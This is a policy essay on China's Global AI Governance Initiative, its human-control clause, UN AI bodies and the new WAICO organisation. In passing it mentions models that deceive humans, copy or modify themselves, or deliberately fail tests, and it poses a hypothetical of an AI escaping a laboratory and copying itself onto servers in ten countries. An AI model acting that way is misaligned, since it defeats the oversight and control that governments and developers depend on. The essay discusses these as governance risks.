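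The Initiative describes AI's risks only as "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". It never singles out the most capable models, and the only misuse it warns of is by terrorists and criminals. However, its phrase "always remains under human control" is firmer than anything about control in the Bletchley Declaration. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that China had another reason to sign, which was to remain included in international talks on AI.

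By 2026, Chinese documents had largely caught up in addressing the most severe AI risks. Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks, and its preface says models could improve themselves faster than humans can foresee or control.

### Safety or censorship

Sceptics can point to the earlier meaning of "controllable". Sheehan writes that Chinese leaders had called for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI for years, and that the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems. China's first binding AI rules also dealt mainly with content.

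A 2024 TC260 standard, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, is more specific about prohibited prompts than about what models can do. Providers must suspend service to a user who enters three prohibited prompts in a row, or five in a day. For models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, it asks providers to pay close attention and be cautious. A company can hardly check whether it has been cautious enough, though it can check whether it has followed the rule on prompts.

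The human-control clause has a different origin, though. Sheehan traces its wording to ethical norms that an expert committee of China's science ministry issued in 2021. The committee's chair, Xue Lan, later joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao in writing a paper that warned unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. When the Communist Party's leaders called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, they did so in a passage on disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity, and covered AI-generated content in a separate section.

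This evidence makes it hard to read the clause as disguised censorship, since a warning about models that deliberately fail tests would not help a censor. But the concern has so far produced mostly voluntary measures. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Eleven months later, the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which had also signed international commitments in Seoul.

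The two aims are also hard to separate in practice. Sheehan and Singer say the party fears that AI will escape human control "and therefore the party's". A government that thinks this way sees a runaway model as both a technical and a political threat, and it can use many of the same tools against both. For example, police can use the same logs to find a user who asked about growing anthrax or one who asked about organising a strike.

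## The call for an international institution under the United Nations

In the last sentence of the Initiative, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about creating "an international institution to govern AI", along with joint work on the main problems of AI's development, security and governance. The quotations are from the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

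China backs only talks here. The sentence gives the institution no mandate, members, budget or powers, and it leaves open whether inspectors could ever enter a data centre. The words "within the United Nations framework" describe the discussions in both the Chinese and English texts, so an independent body could satisfy the clause if states negotiated it at the UN. The Chinese term for the body, 国际人工智能治理机构, is also looser than the English. It means "an international AI governance institution", which might only host meetings, whereas an institution "to govern AI" sounds as if it would make rules.

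Others had called for a new UN body on AI before China did. In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that he welcomed those calls. He mentioned three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research. China's wording is compatible with almost anything in that range.

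### Why China prefers the UN

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, and most of them are developing countries, which tend to side with China on development. China had no part in writing the OECD principles and attended the Bletchley summit as a guest of Britain, but it is a founding member of the UN and has a veto in the Security Council. The UN Charter also protects the "sovereign equality" of states, which fits the Initiative's clauses on sovereignty and on respect for differences between countries.

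There is a case for the UN that doesn't depend on China's interests. A UN advisory body of 39 experts examined seven prominent non-UN schemes for AI governance and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Zeng and colleagues add that AI's risks cross borders, so no country can contain them with its own rules. Their report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, proposes a UN-centred framework that draws on international governance in other fields. They want the framework to be inclusive, with clear responsibilities, but also "authoritative and efficient". Academics and company experts wrote the report as a reference, and it does not commit the Chinese government.

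The UN is weakest on efficiency. The General Assembly decided in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI, agreed on its terms in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, 22 months after the initial decision. In that time, the leading AI companies replaced their best models several times. If anything, the Initiative would slow the process further, because under its ninth recommendation decisions would be made by consensus, which lets one reluctant government hold up all the others.

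Expertise is also a problem, because the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them or for a few national safety institutes. The UN can invite them to advise it, but it cannot make a company submit a model for testing.

### What the UN has set up since 2023

Guterres appointed the advisory body on 26 October 2023, eight days after Xi's speech. Two of its members were Chinese: Zeng Yi, who later co-led the World Internet Conference report, and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who contributed to that report. The body's work was probably the closest thing so far to the discussions the Initiative had asked for, but it did not lead to an institution. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend an international AI agency, but said that states might need one, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and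 more concentrated.

China meanwhile pursued the more modest goal of building countries' AI capacity. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on the subject, 78/311, without a vote. It encourages richer countries to help poorer ones with AI but does not require anyone to provide funding. China and Zambia then set up a Group of Friends to promote the subject at the UN. According to Basu, the group includes eighty countries and UN entities and holds events and seminars.

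On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. It reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report meant to be relevant to policy but not to prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others. Both deal only with non-military AI, so neither can address the Initiative's clause on armed forces.

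In its preliminary report, the panel describes its approach as "balanced", meaning that it weighs the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. An agreed account of the facts would help small countries that have no AI researchers of their own.

At the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva, China's ambassador Jia Guide said on 6 July that the UN should be the main channel and that countries should focus on capacity building, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He also defended countries' freedom to choose their AI products, as China's position paper did that month. In Xinhua's account, he did not ask for a new UN institution.

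If an AI system escaped from a laboratory and copied itself onto rented servers in ten countries, the Scientific Panel could describe the incident in its next report, and governments could discuss it at the next Global Dialogue, in New York in 2027. Neither body could order a cloud company to shut down the servers or make the laboratory hand over its logs. The Security Council could in theory impose binding measures if it judged the escape a threat to international peace, but China and the United States can each veto them, so in practice officials would have to phone one another.

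### The American objection and Basu's charge

The United States once worked with the UN on AI. It led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024 and did not block China's resolution four months later. The policy changed under President Trump. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. If the Assembly had followed the Initiative's rule of consensus, the American objection would have been enough to stop the panel.

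Basu reports that the administration's AI Action Plan mentions diplomacy mainly as a way to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies". He also lists what Washington has given up, including membership of two international groups on digital rights and cyber capacity building, and staff and funding for cyber diplomacy.

Basu also criticises Beijing, arguing that China supports AI talks at the UN because the UN is "a body that it increasingly believes it can control". That belief is hard to verify, and he gives evidence of influence rather than control. Resolution 78/311 passed by consensus, so no government blocked it, and China had to accept a reference to human rights to secure that consensus. China can hold at most two of the forty seats on the Scientific Panel. If its influence is growing because American diplomats have left, as Basu suggests, their return would reduce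 it.

He also predicts that China will use WAICO, its new AI organisation, to build agreement among a smaller group of countries and then bring that agreement to the UN. This seems likely. European Union members also agree on a position before many UN votes, and few people call that controlling the UN.

### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025, together with the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in the same city on 16 July 2026, ten days after Jia's speech in Geneva. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and adheres to the people-centred principle. Those purposes include encouraging respect for human rights, so the agreement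 indirectly invokes human rights, a term the Initiative avoids.

These countries became founding members by signing the agreement, but an agreement does not usually bind a state until the state ratifies or formally accepts it. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified this one on 6 November. Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China had been the first to ratify, counted 38 founding members and described WAICO as still being set up. Russia's government has since accepted the agreement in a decision published on 18 November, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

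Xinhua reports that the agreement covers WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, but it does not report the voting rule, who will fund the organization, or how many ratifications will bring the agreement into force. A group of small states could outvote China if members vote by majority, but China could block any decision if they need consensus. Under either rule, it would be hard to run the organization against China's wishes if it depended on Chinese money.

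More is public about the work WAICO is supposed to do. Xinhua gives three priorities:

- capacity building, through training, joint research and technical cooperation
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting open-source development
- backing the UN, including its Global Digital Compact of 2024 and its development goals

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko expects membership to help promote Russian technology in foreign markets.

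WAICO's priorities do not include regulation. Xinhua describes it as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will place no "unnecessary" constraints on how its members develop AI. Membership will not affect their cooperation with others, which suits Kazakhstan because it also belongs to Pax Silica.

Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South. In his speech on 17 July, reported in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. That averages 1,000 places a year, or about seven for each member of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. He also promised AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and access for 30 countries to an AI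 system that warns of dangerous weather.

Some of those countries want access to computing power, which is more expensive. At a Chinese briefing in New York two weeks later, which China Daily (2026) covered, the Zambian diplomat Moses Jeres said that computing power was still the binding constraint for most of Africa, and he welcomed pledges made in Shanghai on access to it. Pakistan's ambassador said that developing countries needed data, computing power and models to build AI themselves, as well as finished products.

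### Does WAICO answer the call of 2023?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) only partly fulfils the Initiative's call. It will be an international institution and will coordinate work on AI's development, but the Initiative called for discussions at the UN first. Instead, China proposed WAICO, hosted the signing and receives the other members' notices of acceptance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which gave WAICO some standing but did not make it a UN body.

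An organization can be independent of the UN and still have close ties to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency is independent, but states approved its statute at a conference at UN headquarters in 1956, and it reports to the General Assembly and, where necessary, to the Security Council. Xinhua says only that WAICO will explore cooperation with the UN, though the two could still sign an agreement that brings them closer.

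Chinese officials say that WAICO supplements the UN. Fu Cong, China's ambassador in New York, told the same briefing that it would "complement and reinforce" the UN's work, and that China saw the UN as "the main channel and the main platform". Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy on technology, praised the Shanghai conference for making capacity building a priority, then said that the UN should "remain the inclusive home for AI governance". He put it politely, but he was probably worried about a rival to the UN.

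For now, Fu's description is better. WAICO's training and technical help do not weaken the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, and its 38 founding members are only about a fifth of the UN's membership. But if WAICO's members agree on standards for testing AI systems and build their markets around those standards, other countries will have to adapt to rules they never discussed, and WAICO will have bypassed the UN. Until then, the institution the Initiative wanted to discuss does not exist in a form that could govern AI.

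### Scoring the Initiative against the UN bodies

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how China's proposals differ from other schemes. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They read fifteen AI governance texts and institutions and scored the emphasis that each places on certain principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the scores:

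orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means it leans towards sovereignty and development. Separately, they gave each scheme up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows some of the results.

| Text or institution | Orientation | Open to | Machinery (0–5) |
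|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | one region | 5 |
| Bletchley Declaration | −1.0 | a club | 2 |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | all states | 3 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | all states | 3 |
| The Initiative | +1.5 | all states | 1 |
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | all states | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | a club | 1 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap as the first standing organisation that is both open to every state and centred on development. Only the Initiative also combines these features, but it is a declaration rather than an organisation.

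The direction of the gap between the Initiative's +1.5 and the UN bodies' 0.0 looks about right, but the number is not robust. The formula adds three scores and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and appear to lean towards China's side. The Initiative could have full marks for safety and still reach +1.5. The researchers acknowledge that others might score the texts differently and that they have not formally tested agreement between independent coders. Describing the Initiative as open to all states is also odd, because it offers nothing for states to join.

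Before the signing, they predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, that its founding arrangements would set no political condition for joining, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which rich democracies launched in 2020.

The first prediction has held up. Rossiyskaya Gazeta lists the 29 original signatories, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds eight that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. None of the 37 belongs to the G7 or the EU. The second prediction is probably right. Fu says that all countries are welcome, and the signatories include Brazil, Belarus and Myanmar, which does not suggest a political test. The third has also held up, since only Brazil, Senegal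 and Serbia are also in the Global Partnership.

These successes don't prove much, because anyone who expected China's usual diplomatic partners to join a Chinese organisation would have made nearly the same predictions without any theory about a gap in AI governance. However, the list counts against one of Basu's judgements. In May 2026 he wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing was proposing. Two months later more than two dozen developing countries did, although India, Nigeria and Mexico are not among the 37.

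### A deadline from Guterres

No institution can govern the most capable models without the United States, where companies build most of them. The China-US AI Dialogue of September 2026 gave the two governments a direct channel. An agreement to warn each other about an escaped model, for example, would need two signatures instead of those of all 193 UN member states. But developing countries such as Kenya and Brazil would have no say in it, and the Initiative's last recommendation calls for giving such countries a greater voice.

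On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on all countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Xi had asked in July for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", so Beijing can hardly object to the aim. Independent oversight is harder for it to accept, because overseers would have to be able to tell a government that its rules or companies fall short, and the Initiative calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". China could therefore support the framework but resist the overseers, while Washington, on its present policy, would probably reject both.
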